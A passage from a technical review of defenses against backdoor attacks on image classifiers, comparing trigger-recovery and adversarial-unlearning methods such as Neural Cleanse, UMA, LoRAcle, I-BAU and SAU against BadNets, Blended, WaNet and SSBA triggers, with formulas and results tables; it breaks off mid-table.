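However, the search may only need to find a fainter or partial copy of the blend. In PubFig, it found a working trigger with 30% of the original mask, and Chen and colleagues' models reacted to a blended pattern at several opacities. A defender who knows the label can also lower $\lambda$, since there are no masks to compare, although this makes the search more likely to find unrelated patterns. Blended triggers therefore fit the small-mask assumption poorly, but recovery is still possible.

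Neural Cleanse looks for one mask and one pattern that work on all images, but SSBA's encoder produces a different residual for each image. Li and colleagues argue that a reconstructed trigger can be valid only if the attacker used the same trigger on every image.

Their transfer test supports this for ImageNet but not for faces, where a residual made for one image nearly always worked on another. But such a residual covers the whole picture, so the size penalty would still make the search less likely to find it.

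### Testing SSBA against Neural Cleanse

Li and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse with its default settings on models attacked with BadNets, Blended and SSBA. On ResNet-18, SSBA had a lower anomaly index than the other two attacks. The recovered patterns resembled the white square in the corner for BadNets and Blended, but were "meaningless" for SSBA.

The results on a second network, VGG-16, were less clear. SSBA again had the lowest index on ImageNet, but on faces it had the highest of the three, so Neural Cleanse gave the SSBA model a more suspicious score than the BadNets one. Li and colleagues still count this result as a success for SSBA because the recovered pattern looked meaningless.

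The appearance of a recovered pattern is a poor test of whether it works as a trigger. Unlike a backdoor triggered by an easily recognized white square, SSBA has no single picture that the pattern could resemble. In the Trojan models, Neural Cleanse found triggers that worked even though they did not look like the original ones. The high index on faces is consistent with one shared pattern being able to activate the SSBA backdoor there, as the transfer test suggests. Li and colleagues could have settled this by fine-tuning on the recovered patterns and measuring the ASR afterwards, but they report only the index and the pictures.

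Since their Blended attack was only a faint corner square, the test also doesn't show whether Neural Cleanse would recover a full-image blend.

SSBA did well against five other defenses in the same paper:

- **Fine-pruning:** After pruning 20% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, the ASR stayed above 95% for SSBA but fell below 10% for Blended.
- **DF-TND:** This defense computes a universal perturbation for each class and checks whether one class's score rises far more than the rest. The target class did not have the largest rise on either dataset, even after Li and colleagues tuned the settings in the defense's favor.
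- **STRIP:** This defense overlays other pictures on a suspicious image and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Predictions on SSBA images varied more than on images from the other two attacks, which makes them harder to catch.
- **SentiNet:** This defense uses heat maps of the regions that influence a prediction. They picked out the square in BadNets and Blended but did not locate SSBA's trigger.
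- **Spectral Signatures:** This defense looks for images with unusual internal features. It gave high outlier scores to clean images.

The DF-TND result is the most relevant to the single-trigger question, since DF-TND also searches for one change that works on many images. But DF-TND tests whether the target class stands out from the others, and a defender who already knows the label doesn't need that test.

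### Natural features in place of the trigger

When the target label is "cat", the search can return any pattern that makes the model answer "cat". That could be the trigger, but it could also be pointed ears, whiskers, fur, or a texture that looks like noise to people but that the network classifies as a cat. Some of these patterns are universal perturbations, which clean models have too. Zhao and colleagues argue that this confusion is a large part of why newer backdoors are hard to detect.

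Even if the defender knows the target label is "cat", a search for the trigger can find ordinary cat features instead. The size penalty helps if the trigger is a small patch, which should be penalized less than a convincing pair of ears. It helps less with Blended. If the defender then unlearns the wrong pattern, the model learns that a dog with some cat-like texture is still a dog, which could make it worse at recognizing real cats and leave the backdoor intact.

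UMA (unlearning-based model ablation) removes the natural features before it searches for a trigger. It fine-tunes a copy of the model until real cats get no higher a "cat" score than other animals and objects normally do. To preserve any backdoor, it adds loss terms that keep the copy's answers on other classes close to the original's, and it freezes the first 40–50% of the layers. UMA then searches the copy for a mask and pattern. Cat features no longer produce the answer "cat" as easily, so the trigger should be the easiest remaining way to produce it.

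Some natural features may survive, so UMA also tests each recovered pattern on a second model, trained quickly from scratch on clean images. Natural features tend to work across models, while a backdoor trigger should work only on the model that learned it. UMA therefore rejects any pattern that fools the second model on at least 30% of inputs. This test approximates Zhu and colleagues' condition that a clean model should still give a stand-in its true label. The second model doesn't have to be accurate enough to replace the original.

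Zhao and colleagues measured how much the ablation contributes, using 50 backdoored and 50 clean CIFAR-10 models for each attack. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a backdoored model looks more suspicious than a clean one. Random guessing would give 50%. Neither column includes the test on a second model.

| Attack | Search on the original model | Search on the ablated copy |
|---|---|---|
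| Large patch | 68.8% | 88.8% |
| Composite (mixes features of existing classes) | 50.3% | 89.0% |
| Reflection | 59.4% | 86.1% |
| Image filter | 96.0% | 94.0% |
| Frequency domain | 53.6% | 90.0% |
| Average | 65.6% | 89.6% |

Ablation made a large difference for every attack except the image filter, which the ordinary search already detected. Adding the second model lowered the false alarm rate from 24% to 6.4%, but the share of backdoors that UMA missed rose from 7.6% to 14.8%. For the composite attack, that share rose from 4% to 28%, perhaps because the recovered triggers contained natural features that also fooled the clean model.

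Zhao and colleagues also tested 1,000 models from a 2022 competition. Half of the models had backdoors designed to be hard to detect, split evenly between patch and blended triggers. UMA averaged an AUC of 91%, compared with 71.8% for Neural Cleanse, but the published results don't separate the two kinds of trigger. On one CIFAR-10 model, UMA took 195 seconds and Neural Cleanse took 800.

UMA only detects backdoors, and Zhao and colleagues did not test it on SSBA. A defender who knows the label could ablate that class in a copy of the model, recover a trigger from the copy, and unlearn it in the original. This seems worth trying, particularly for Blended, but the detection results don't show how well the repair would work.

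BTI-DBF, named for "decoupling benign features", first finds which of the model's internal features are enough to classify clean images correctly. It then searches for an image change that leaves those features mostly unchanged but strongly affects the others. A cat-like texture should do badly in this search because it changes the features the model uses to recognize cats.

### LoRAcle and the size of the recovered mask

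In *LoRA as Oracle*, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) use the recovered mask to choose between two repairs. Their system, LoRAcle, freezes the model's weights and trains a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the existing ones. The adapter has 8,000 to 16,000 parameters, compared with 8 to 87 million in the full models.

LoRAcle can also estimate the target label. It fits an adapter toward each class and looks for a class that needs an unusually small update in a direction the weights already favor. Across BadNets, Blended and WaNet models, this identified the right label 86.7% of the time, compared with 35.1% for Neural Cleanse. A defender who knows the label can go straight to the repair:

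1. Run the Neural Cleanse search three times for the target label and keep the smallest mask.
2. If the mask is compact, stamp the trigger on 2,000 clean images, keep their true labels, and train the adapter on these and on unstamped images.
3. If the mask is diffuse, discard the trigger and briefly fine-tune on clean images.

The reasoning behind the third step is that a trigger covering the whole image relies on many of the same features as clean images, so ordinary training should disturb it. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, however, clean fine-tuning barely weakened the BadNets backdoors, which use small patches. The mask was compact in about 71% of Arazzi and Nocera's settings.

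The table shows the ASR before and after repair, averaged over four network types, for models whose target label LoRAcle had identified correctly. The attacker had poisoned 20% of the training data.

| Dataset | BadNets | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 79% → 18.5% | 100% → 48.5% | 95% → 10.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99% → 26.8% | 98% → 13.6% | 79% → 31.6% |
| GTSRB | 99% → 7.2% | 99% → 3.2% | 86% → 18.4% |
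| CIFAR-100 | 100% → 46.1% | 87% → 7.3% | 88% → 17.7% |

Small patches do not appear to be the easiest triggers to recover and unlearn. After repair, BadNets, which uses a small patch, has a higher ASR than Blended on three of the four datasets. Averaged over all four, the remaining ASR is about 25% for BadNets, 18% for Blended and 20% for WaNet.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, results after repair were worse for BadNets than for Blended in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and network, although Arazzi and Nocera say that the worst results are concentrated on DenseNet networks and on the diffuse Blended and WaNet triggers. DenseNet does have some very poor results, including an ASR of 92% after repair for WaNet on CIFAR-10. BadNets may have done worse than Blended because the search sometimes found a compact pattern that wasn't the attacker's patch. On CIFAR-100, the remaining ASR for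 BadNets ranged from 14% on one network to 74% on another.

These figures may be optimistic. For each repair, Arazzi and Nocera kept the version of the model with the lowest ASR, provided its clean accuracy was within five points of the original. A defender who has never seen the trigger can't measure the attacker's ASR, so can't select a version this way. Arazzi and Nocera also don't report recovered accuracy, so we don't know how many triggered images the repaired models classified correctly.

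I-BAU and NAD, two defenses that retrain the whole model, left a lower average ASR than LoRAcle (8.3% and 12.7%, against 19.9%), but their average clean accuracy was also lower (54.6% and 64.5%, against 78.2%). The comparison is imperfect because I-BAU and NAD ran on only two of the four network types.

Knowing the label mattered most for Narcissus, a clean-label attack that adds a faint pattern to the whole image. In the CIFAR-10 models, the search produced a mask of about 30 to 50 pixels for every class. The true target's mask was the sixth smallest of ten on one network and the ninth on another, so mask size could not be used to find the label. Once Arazzi and Nocera supplied the correct label, LoRAcle reduced the ASR from about 100% to between 0% and 8.7%, but also lowered clean accuracy by 1.9 to 14 points. On ResNet-18, unlearning any of three wrong labels had no effect on the ASR.

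Those masks are also much smaller than an exact copy of Blended's trigger, which would have a mask size of 205. If other CIFAR-10 models have similarly small patterns for every class, the size penalty will favor those patterns over Blended's real trigger. However, Arazzi and Nocera describe the Narcissus masks elsewhere in the paper as large and diffuse, which is hard to reconcile with 30 to 50 pixels.

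LoRAcle was not tested on SSBA. WaNet is the closest of the tested attacks, but it applies the same warping field to every image, so its results are a poor guide to SSBA, whose encoder computes a new trigger for each image. On an SSBA model, the search might return a diffuse mask, and LoRAcle would then fine-tune on clean images without unlearning any trigger. The search might also return a compact pattern unrelated to the hidden string, and LoRAcle would unlearn that pattern instead of the real trigger.

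## Unlearning one perturbation for all images or one for each

A defender who recovers one trigger and then repairs the model has only one chance to find the right pattern. Adversarial unlearning instead repeatedly finds perturbations that make the current model fail and trains the model to resist them. Each search can look for a single perturbation that works on the whole clean set or a separate one for each image. Published results only partly fit the expectation that a single perturbation suits Blended and separate ones suit SSBA.

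### A search inside a training loop

Zhu and colleagues write the problem at two levels. The outer level chooses the model's weights to minimize the error on clean images plus the error on perturbed ones. The inner level chooses perturbations from the perturbation set $S$ that make the second error as large as possible. For $n$ clean images, the universal form of this second part is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\delta\in S}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(h_\theta(x_i+\delta),y_i\big)$$

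and the individual form is

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta_i\in S}\ \ell\big(h_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big)$$

The universal and individual forms differ only in the position of the maximum. In the universal form it is outside the sum, so every image gets the same $\delta$, while in the individual form it is inside the sum, so each image gets its own $\delta_i$.

The individual search always does at least as much damage as the universal search, since it could use the same perturbation for every image if that were best. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32×32 pixels in three colors), so with 2,500 clean images the universal search optimizes 3,072 numbers and the individual search optimizes about 7.7 million. These extra numbers allow the individual search to match a trigger that varies between images, but also to find many perturbations that have nothing to do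 with the backdoor.

A toy case with two images, A and B, shows what the universal search can miss. Suppose one pixel is 0.5 in both images, and the search may raise or lower it by up to 0.2. With a fixed trigger, the model gives either image the target label when the pixel is above 0.6. With a sample-specific trigger, the model gives A the target label when the pixel is above 0.6, but gives B that label when the pixel is below 0.4.

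| Change to the pixel | Fixed trigger activates on | Sample-specific trigger activates on |
|---|---|---|
| +0.2 on both images | A and B | A only |
| −0.2 on both images | Neither | B only |
| +0.2 on A, −0.2 on B | A only | A and B |

One perturbation is enough for the fixed trigger. For the sample-specific trigger, no single perturbation works on both images, because they need opposite changes.

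The universal search may still remove both backdoors eventually. If it picks +0.2 first, the outer step trains the model to classify A correctly. The next search will find −0.2, which still works on B. This takes two rounds instead of one, and it succeeds only if training on B doesn't undo the correction on A. With thousands of images that each need a different change, this could take a very long time.

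Real images also have many pixels, so a single perturbation can include a change in one corner for A and a change in another for B. The two conflict only where they need incompatible changes to the same pixels. SSBA residuals transferred well between faces but poorly between ImageNet pictures, so the disadvantage of using one perturbation for all images probably depends on the data.

### I-BAU and its gradient

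In *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021) solve the universal form with a method called I-BAU. They chose this form because an attacker normally wants the same trigger to work on any image. The inner search is untargeted and covers every perturbation $\delta$ whose $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of its squared values, is at most some limit $C$.

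Zeng and colleagues regard Neural Cleanse as a special case of the same problem, in which the defender solves the inner part and then the outer part, ignoring how they affect each other.

The obvious procedure is to compute a universal perturbation with an existing algorithm, fine-tune the model against it, and repeat. In 20 runs on a BadNets model, the attack success rate fell slowly and erratically, and the runs differed widely. The paper attributes this partly to the existing algorithm, which adds together perturbations computed for each image, so they can cancel out, and partly to the procedure's use of the wrong gradient in the outer step.

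Let $H(\delta,\theta)$ be the average loss in the universal form. Changing the weights $\theta$ affects this loss directly, and also indirectly, because it slightly changes which perturbation $\delta$ is most harmful. Ordinary adversarial training leaves the indirect effect out of the gradient. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the search has found the exact maximum, where a tiny shift in $\delta$ makes no difference to the loss. But a search that stops after a few steps rarely finds it, and Zeng and colleagues add that the theorem requires a convex loss, which neural networks don't have.

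I-BAU therefore includes both effects. If $\delta(\theta)$ is the perturbation the search finds for the weights $\theta$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta H+(\nabla_\theta\delta)^\top\,\nabla_\delta H$$

The first term is the direct effect. In the second, $\nabla_\theta\delta$ describes how the perturbation changes with the weights, and $\nabla_\delta H$ describes how the loss changes with the perturbation.

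The response $\nabla_\theta\delta$ would be expensive to calculate by tracing every step of the search. The implicit function theorem offers a shortcut. If the search always ends where the slope $\nabla_\delta H$ is zero, that condition must continue to hold as the weights change. Differentiating it gives

$$\nabla_\theta\delta=-\big(\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}H\big)^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\delta\theta}H$$

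The resulting gradient is called an implicit hypergradient. It is "implicit" because it comes from this condition, and a "hypergradient" because it passes through the solution of another optimization problem.

A one-dimensional example shows the benefit. Let $H=\theta\delta-\delta^2/2$ and $\theta=1$. The exact maximum is at $\delta=1$, and the correct gradient for the weights there is also 1. Suppose the search stops early, at $\delta=0.6$. The direct effect alone is then 0.6, which is too small. The loss still has a slope of $1-0.6=0.4$ in $\delta$, and the formula gives a response of 1, so the corrected gradient is $0.6+0.4\times1=1$, the same as at the exact maximum.

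The result is exact only because this $H$ is quadratic. In a real network, I-BAU applies the formula at points that only approximately meet the condition behind it. If the search ends at the size limit, the slope is usually not zero there either. Zeng and colleagues defend the approximation by analogy with optimization methods that tolerate errors in the second derivatives they use. Their convergence proof also relies on convexity assumptions, so the case for the method is mostly experimental.

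One round of I-BAU has four steps:

1. Set $\delta$ to zero.
2. Take several gradient steps that raise the average loss on the clean images, keeping the norm of $\delta$ below $C$.
3. Estimate the correction with about five rounds of an iterative solver, which avoids inverting a very large matrix.
4. Update the weights with the corrected gradient.

In the same stability test, I-BAU lowered the ASR quickly and more smoothly, often in a single round. But it differs from the obvious procedure in both its search method and its gradient, so the comparison doesn't show how much the hypergradient contributes.

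There is also a statistical argument for using one perturbation. Zeng and colleagues derive an upper bound on how often a repaired linear model fails on new images. A similar bound for individual perturbations has an extra factor of $\sqrt d$ in one of its terms, where $d$ is the number of values in an image ($\sqrt d$ is about 55 for CIFAR-10). Robustness learned from a small clean set should therefore carry over to new images more reliably when all images share one perturbation. With only 100 clean images, I-BAU cut the ASR of a Trojan Watermark model from 99.96% to 4.00%, although clean accuracy fell from 84.92% to 76.9%.

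### I-BAU on CIFAR-10

Zeng and colleagues ran their main CIFAR-10 tests on a small network trained with 20% of its images poisoned, and set $C=10$. They gave each defense 5,000 clean images and measured the results on another 5,000. The "Smooth" trigger in the table is LF, and "all-to-all" is an attack in which the BadNets patch moves every image to the next class.

| Trigger | ASR before | ASR after Neural Cleanse | ASR after I-BAU | Clean accuracy before → after I-BAU |
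|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 98.28% | 8.76% | 12.30% | 84.94% → 83.35% |
| Blended (Hello Kitty) | 99.78% | 33.96% | 12.96% | 84.82% → 82.30% |
| Invisible, few pixels | 100% | 8.78% | 9.54% | 85.36% → 84.08% |
| Invisible, small $\ell_2$ norm | 100% | 8.08% | 7.48% | 85.26% → 83.48% |
| Smooth | 99.24% | 46.88% | 18.30% | 85.34% → 83.46% |
| Trojan Square | 99.66% | 8.02% | 9.82% | 84.76% → 83.18% |
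| Trojan Watermark | 99.96% | 6.02% | 3.42% | 84.92% → 83.58% |
| All-to-all | 85.02% | 82.88% | 10.46% | 86.38% → 80.34% |

I-BAU did about as well as Neural Cleanse on most of the single-target triggers and much better on Blended and Smooth. Those two triggers spread over the whole image, so they poorly fit Neural Cleanse's assumption of a small mask, which I-BAU does not make. I-BAU was also faster, taking 6.82 seconds on average to bring the ASR below 20%, compared with 384.92 seconds for Neural Cleanse.

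Two details make these results look better than they might otherwise. Zeng and colleagues count a defense as successful when the ASR is near 10%, because random guessing among ten classes would produce the target label that often. An accurate clean model should assign that label to triggered images from other classes much less often. They also report I-BAU at the round where its clean accuracy had fallen to about that of the most effective competing defense. A defender running only I-BAU wouldn't know to stop there.

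In a further test, one model contained seven triggers, each with a different target label. I-BAU took over 200 rounds to lower the average ASR from 98.37% to 12.96%, and clean accuracy fell by more than eight points. Neural Cleanse found none of the triggers. As in the toy case, repeated universal searches can deal with several patterns, but more patterns take more work.

### I-BAU on triggers that are not additive

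All the triggers in the main tests were fixed patterns. In an appendix, Zeng and colleagues tested I-BAU on four CIFAR-10 attacks that they consider non-additive.

| Attack | How it works | ASR before → after | Clean accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic replacement | Replaces the whole image with one picture of Hello Kitty | 100% → 0% | 83.82% → 82.12% |
| WaNet | Bends every image with the same warping field | 99.62% → 10.80% | 94.36% → 92.86% |
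| Input-Aware | Computes a new pattern for each image | 99.20% → 9.58% | 87.28% → 86.46% |
| Hidden trigger | Hides computed noise in the poisoned training images | 89.00% → 11.10% | 73.41% → 84.58% |

Semantic replacement is a weak test because every triggered image is the same picture, so the attack success rate (ASR) can only be 0% or 100%. The hidden-trigger attack initially had an ASR of only 18.30%, and Zeng and colleagues had to strengthen its noise considerably to make the backdoor effective enough to test removal. With 90 rounds of I-BAU instead of 20, the attack's ASR fell to 0.23%.

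Input-Aware matters most here because it is sample-specific. The ASR fell by about 90 points, even though its designers trained the model to ignore patterns made for other images, which should make a universal perturbation work poorly. The search may have found a change that activates a mechanism common to all the triggers. Alternatively, training on perturbed images may have disrupted the backdoor even though the perturbation didn't match any trigger. Zeng and colleagues don't report how far fine-tuning on clean images alone lowers the ASR in this test, a result that would help to separate these explanations.

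Later tests of I-BAU produced less consistent results. Wei and colleagues ran it against the Input-Aware attack on CIFAR-10, and the ASR after unlearning was 63.36% with 10% of the training data poisoned but 7.63% with 5% poisoned. On Tiny ImageNet, with 10% poisoned, the ASR after unlearning was 56.12%.

I-BAU also failed on BadNets, a fixed trigger, leaving an ASR of 98.31% on Tiny ImageNet compared with 1.21% on CIFAR-10. One perturbation could in principle have most of the same effect as a fixed patch on every image, so the form of the trigger can't explain this failure. The search may not have found the patch, or the repair may have been too brief. These results are evidence about I-BAU with particular settings as much as about universal perturbations.

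### Shared adversarial examples

Wei and colleagues argue that I-BAU has no guarantee against triggers that vary between images. Their method, shared adversarial unlearning (SAU), computes a perturbation for each image. It compares the model under repair with a frozen copy of the backdoored model to avoid training on too many irrelevant perturbations.

An adversarial example is shared if both models give it the same wrong label. Suppose the target label is "airplane" and the image is a perturbed dog:

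| Frozen backdoored model | Model under repair | Shared? |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | Airplane | Yes |
| Dog | Cat | No, only the model under repair is wrong |
| Airplane | Cat | No, the models make different mistakes |

Only the first row can show a backdoor that survived the repair. In the second row, the original model classified the image correctly, so the change did not activate the backdoor in that model. In the third row, the change may have activated the backdoor in the original model, but the repaired model no longer outputs the attacker's chosen label.

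This observation tightens the earlier bound on the ASR. We consider only clean images from outside the target class and assume that the attacker's change to each image lies in $S$.

If the trigger worked on an image against the original model and still works after the repair, both models label the triggered image "airplane", which makes it a shared adversarial example. The change that produced it lies in $S$, so a perfect search of $S$ would find at least one shared example for that image. Among the images on which the trigger originally worked, the number of surviving attacks therefore can't exceed the number that have a shared example in $S$.

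The frozen model does not help with the few images on which the trigger did not work originally. For these, Wei and colleagues count every image that the model under repair misclassifies after some change in $S$. This count again includes every image on which the trigger now works.

Adding the two counts and dividing by the number of images gives what they call the sub-adversarial risk, $R_{\text{sub}}$. If $R_{\text{bd}}$ is the ASR and $R_{\text{adv}}$ is the share of images that any change in $S$ can make the model misclassify, then

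$$R_{\text{bd}}\le R_{\text{sub}}\le R_{\text{adv}}$$

The second inequality holds because every shared adversarial example is also an ordinary one. Suppose there are 100 images and the trigger originally worked on 98. After some repair, $S$ contains ordinary adversarial examples for 80 of those 98 and for the other 2 images, but shared examples for only 10 of the 98. The ordinary upper bound on the ASR is then 82%, and the new one is 12%.

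The defender can't calculate $R_{\text{sub}}$ without knowing the target label and which images the trigger worked on, so SAU looks for shared examples on all clean images. Treating the trigger as if it had worked on every image introduces an error of at most one minus the original ASR, or 2 points in this example. SAU also runs its search for only a few steps and may miss some shared examples, so a low value in training doesn't prove that the ASR is low.

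A shared example may have nothing to do with the backdoor. If a perturbation makes a dog look like a cat, both models may classify the image as a cat, and so might a model that never had a backdoor. SAU can't rule out such examples because it has no clean model to compare against.

### How SAU searches and trains

SAU looks for shared examples by maximizing a weighted sum of two terms. Let $p_\theta$ and $p_{\text{bd}}$ be the probabilities that the model under repair and the frozen model give to the classes for the perturbed image $x+\delta$:

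$$L_{\text{adv}}=\tfrac12\big[\ell(p_\theta,y)+\ell(p_{\text{bd}},y)\big],\qquad L_{\text{share}}=-\mathrm{JS}(p_\theta,p_{\text{bd}})$$

The first term, $L_{\text{adv}}$, grows as both models become more wrong about the true label. The second, $L_{\text{share}}$, is the negative of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they match, so this term is highest when the models agree. Wei and colleagues give $L_{\text{adv}}$ a weight of 0.01 and $L_{\text{share}}$ a weight of 1. The second term may dominate less than these weights suggest, because the first has no upper limit, while the divergence can't exceed about 0.69.

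The two models are identical at the start, so $L_{\text{share}}$ is zero for every perturbation. The first search is therefore an ordinary adversarial search, and the second term affects later searches only once the repair starts to change the model.

The outer step minimizes the ordinary loss on clean images plus the unlearning loss described earlier. An indicator, $\mathbb{1}(\tilde y\ne y)$, switches this loss off when the frozen model's label $\tilde y$ is correct:

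$$L_{\text{sar}}=-\mathbb{1}(\tilde y\ne y)\,\log\big(1-p_{\theta,\tilde y}\big)$$

If the model being repaired gives the wrong label a probability of 98%, the loss is 3.91. It falls to 0.69 at 50% and to 0.11 at 10%.

The full algorithm is:

1. Make two copies of the backdoored model and freeze one.
2. Take a small batch of clean images and start a perturbation for each.
3. Take five steps of projected gradient descent that raise $0.01L_{\text{adv}}+L_{\text{share}}$, trimming the perturbations back into $S$ after each step.
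4. Update the other copy's weights to lower the clean loss plus $L_{\text{sar}}$.
5. Repeat for all batches, for 100 passes through the clean images on CIFAR-10 or 20 on Tiny ImageNet.

Wei and colleagues allow each value in an image to change by at most 0.2 and use a step of the same size, so an unchanged value can reach the limit in one step. They also freeze the averages the network uses to normalize its internal features, because a mixture of clean and heavily perturbed images would distort them.

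SAU worked with as few as 500 clean CIFAR-10 images. With 50, it still lowered the ASR to between 0.30% and 11.62% on the three attacks tested, but clean accuracy fell to between 67% and 74%. This result is consistent with the theory that individual perturbations need more data, though I-BAU's test with 100 images used a different network and attack.

### What the Tiny ImageNet ablation shows about the search

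SAU differs from ordinary adversarial training in both its search and its training loss. To separate their effects, Wei and colleagues replaced each with its ordinary counterpart. The ordinary search looks for any adversarial example, and the ordinary loss trains on perturbed images with their true labels. They ran every combination for 20 passes on Tiny ImageNet. The table gives clean accuracy followed by ASR, averaged over five runs.

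| Search | Training on perturbed images | BadNets | Blended | LF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | SAU loss | 50.60% / 0.27% | 51.47% / 0.02% | 51.31% / 0.72% |
| Shared | True labels | 37.21% / 0.30% | 38.35% / 1.77% | 36.68% / 0.17% |
| Ordinary | SAU loss | 53.05% / 28.57% | 53.16% / 69.22% | 52.57% / 68.65% |
| Ordinary | True labels | 46.66% / 2.48% | 46.39% / 38.03% | 46.69% / 13.68% |

The shared search causes most of the fall in ASR. With either kind of training, it reduced ASR to below 2% on all three attacks. SAU's training loss mainly preserves clean accuracy, which was about 13 to 15 points higher than after training on true labels.

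Combining the ordinary search with SAU's loss gave the worst ASR, probably because the ordinary search finds many examples that fool only the model under repair. The frozen model classifies these examples correctly, so $L_{\text{sar}}$ is zero and the model under repair learns nothing from them.

This comparison does not include recovered accuracy. Training on true labels might restore more triggered images to their correct class, but it would have to restore many more to make up for the loss on clean images.

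All three attacks in the ablation use fixed triggers, and all four combinations compute a separate perturbation for each image. The ablation therefore shows that individual perturbations can unlearn fixed triggers very well, but not that they do better than a universal one. Comparing the scores of I-BAU and SAU doesn't show which kind works better either, because the two methods also differ in their gradients, losses and size limits.

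### The universal bound needs a fixed additive trigger

Wei and colleagues also prove a version of their bound for universal perturbations. It requires an additional assumption, that the attacker adds exactly the same $\Delta$ to every image:

$$g(x;\Delta)=x+\Delta$$

If so, the universal search includes $\Delta$, and the worst perturbation in that search must fool the model at least as often as the trigger does. The individual bound requires only that the change to each image lie in $S$, and the changes can differ between images.

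The toy case shows why the universal bound fails without this assumption. The sample-specific trigger succeeds on both images, so its ASR is 100%. The best universal perturbation succeeds on only one, so the universal risk is 50%, which is too low to be an upper bound on the ASR.

SSBA and, strictly speaking, Blended violate the universal assumption because the change each makes depends on the image. A single perturbation can come close to Blended, and the model will probably react to the approximation, but this argument relies on the model's behavior and is not part of the proof. Of the seven attacks described earlier, SIG and LF fit the assumption best because each adds one fixed pattern to every image.

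### Triggers outside the perturbation set

Both bounds also require the attacker's changes to lie inside $S$. Wei and colleagues measured the largest change WaNet makes to any value in each image. The average over images was 0.172 on CIFAR-10 and 0.348 on Tiny ImageNet, compared with SAU's limit of 0.2. SAU reduced WaNet's ASR to 1.02% on CIFAR-10 but failed on Tiny ImageNet. Wei and colleagues attribute the failure to the size of the trigger and say that I-BAU has the same weakness.

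Size may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. When Wei and colleagues halved SAU's limit to 0.1 on CIFAR-10, WaNet's average change was 1.7 times the limit, the same ratio as on Tiny ImageNet. SAU still cut WaNet's ASR to 3.12%, though clean accuracy fell by about five points. The white BadNets square exceeds the limit by more, since it can raise a black pixel by 1.0, but SAU reduced its ASR to 1.53% on CIFAR-10 and 0.53% on Tiny ImageNet.

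The bound therefore holds when the trigger lies inside $S$, but the model can be repaired even when it doesn't. A trimmed version of the trigger may still activate the backdoor, and unlearning that version may be enough. The failure on WaNet may also be related to Tiny ImageNet, where SAU had a tenth as many clean images per class and made a fifth as many passes through them.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, Blended with $\alpha=0.2$ changes each value by at most 0.2, which is within SAU's limit.

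The scale matters because many programs rescale images before passing them to a network. Zeng and colleagues use values from 0 to 1 for I-BAU, and had to reload the images for their Input-Aware test because that attack's code used a range from −1.99 to 2.13. A limit of 0.2 on that wider scale would equal about 0.05 on the 0 to 1 scale. The Blended trigger would then exceed the limit wherever the pattern and the image differ by more than about a quarter of the full range. This might not matter much in practice, though, because SAU left about 6% ASR on Blended whether the limit was 0.2 or 0.1.

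I-BAU limits the $\ell_2$ norm of the whole perturbation instead of the change to each value, so it allows different triggers. A 3×3 white square on a black background has a norm of about 5.2, well within the usual limit of 10. A Blended trigger at $\alpha=0.2$ could have a norm of 11.1 on a CIFAR-10 image if every value changed by the maximum. If the pattern and image typically differ by 80 brightness levels out of 255, the norm is only about 3.5, or about 7 on the larger images of Tiny ImageNet. This limit can therefore cover small, bright patches as well as most faint changes to the whole image.

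Zeng and colleagues tested different limits on the perturbation's norm, using a traffic-sign model with a Trojan Watermark trigger of norm 8.7. They tried limits of 0.5, 5, 10 and 20, and also no limit beyond the valid range of pixel values. Repairs were effective with limits above 8.7, and large limits reduced clean accuracy only slightly, so Zeng and colleagues recommend a generous limit.

There is independent evidence that small limits are a problem for sample-specific triggers. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes searches for alternative triggers, which are changes other than the attacker's that also activate a backdoor. At small size limits, these searches worked least well on Input-Aware models, probably because the attacker's triggers differ between images. At larger limits, the triggers they found reached a high ASR on those models too.

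However, raising the limit is riskier for an individual search. If the limit is high enough, the search can turn a picture of a dog into one that really resembles a cat, and unlearning that change would damage the model. This is probably harder for a universal perturbation, which has to mislead the model about many different images. Wei and colleagues suggest that future methods combine several kinds of perturbation set. One could allow large changes to a few pixels, and another could allow small changes to all of them. The combination might also have to include warps to cover WaNet properly.

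## What knowing the target label adds

I-BAU and SAU use untargeted searches, but a defender who knows the target label can run a targeted one. In *Neural Polarizer*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested two targeted searches, one that finds a single perturbation for all images and one that finds a separate perturbation for each image. They concluded that the single perturbation is effective against trigger-additive attacks, while separate perturbations are better at removing sample-specific attacks.

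Both searches used the label, so this conclusion is about sharing a perturbation and doesn't show whether the label helps. A defender can aim at a given label without looking for one trigger that works on every image, or look for such a trigger without aiming at a given label. The two choices are easy to confuse because Neural Cleanse does both.

### Four possible searches

| | One perturbation for all images | A separate perturbation for each image |
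|---|---|---|
| Label unknown | Raise the average error on the true labels, as in I-BAU | Raise each image's error on its true label, as in the first search of SAU |
| Label known | Lower the average error on the target label | Lower each image's error on the target label |

If $\hat y$ is the target label, the two searches in the bottom row are

$$\min_{\delta\in S}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(h_\theta(x_i+\delta),\hat y\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{\delta_i\in S}\ \ell\big(h_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\hat y\big)\ \text{ for each } i.$$

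Only the search changes. The outer step can still train the model to give perturbed images their true labels.

Suppose the target label is "airplane" and the perturbation set contains two changes to a picture of a dog. The first makes it resemble a cat and lowers the probability of "dog" to 0.2%, an error of 6.2. The second resembles the trigger, makes the model answer "airplane" and lowers the probability of "dog" to 1%, an error of 4.6. An untargeted search selects the first change because its error is larger, while a search for "airplane" selects the second. This holds whether or not the trigger is the same for every image, so knowing the label should help against both Blended and SSBA.

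Whether the trigger is fixed or sample-specific should affect the other choice. The table shows the results one would predict from how the two attacks change an image.

| Search | Blended | SSBA |
|---|---|---|
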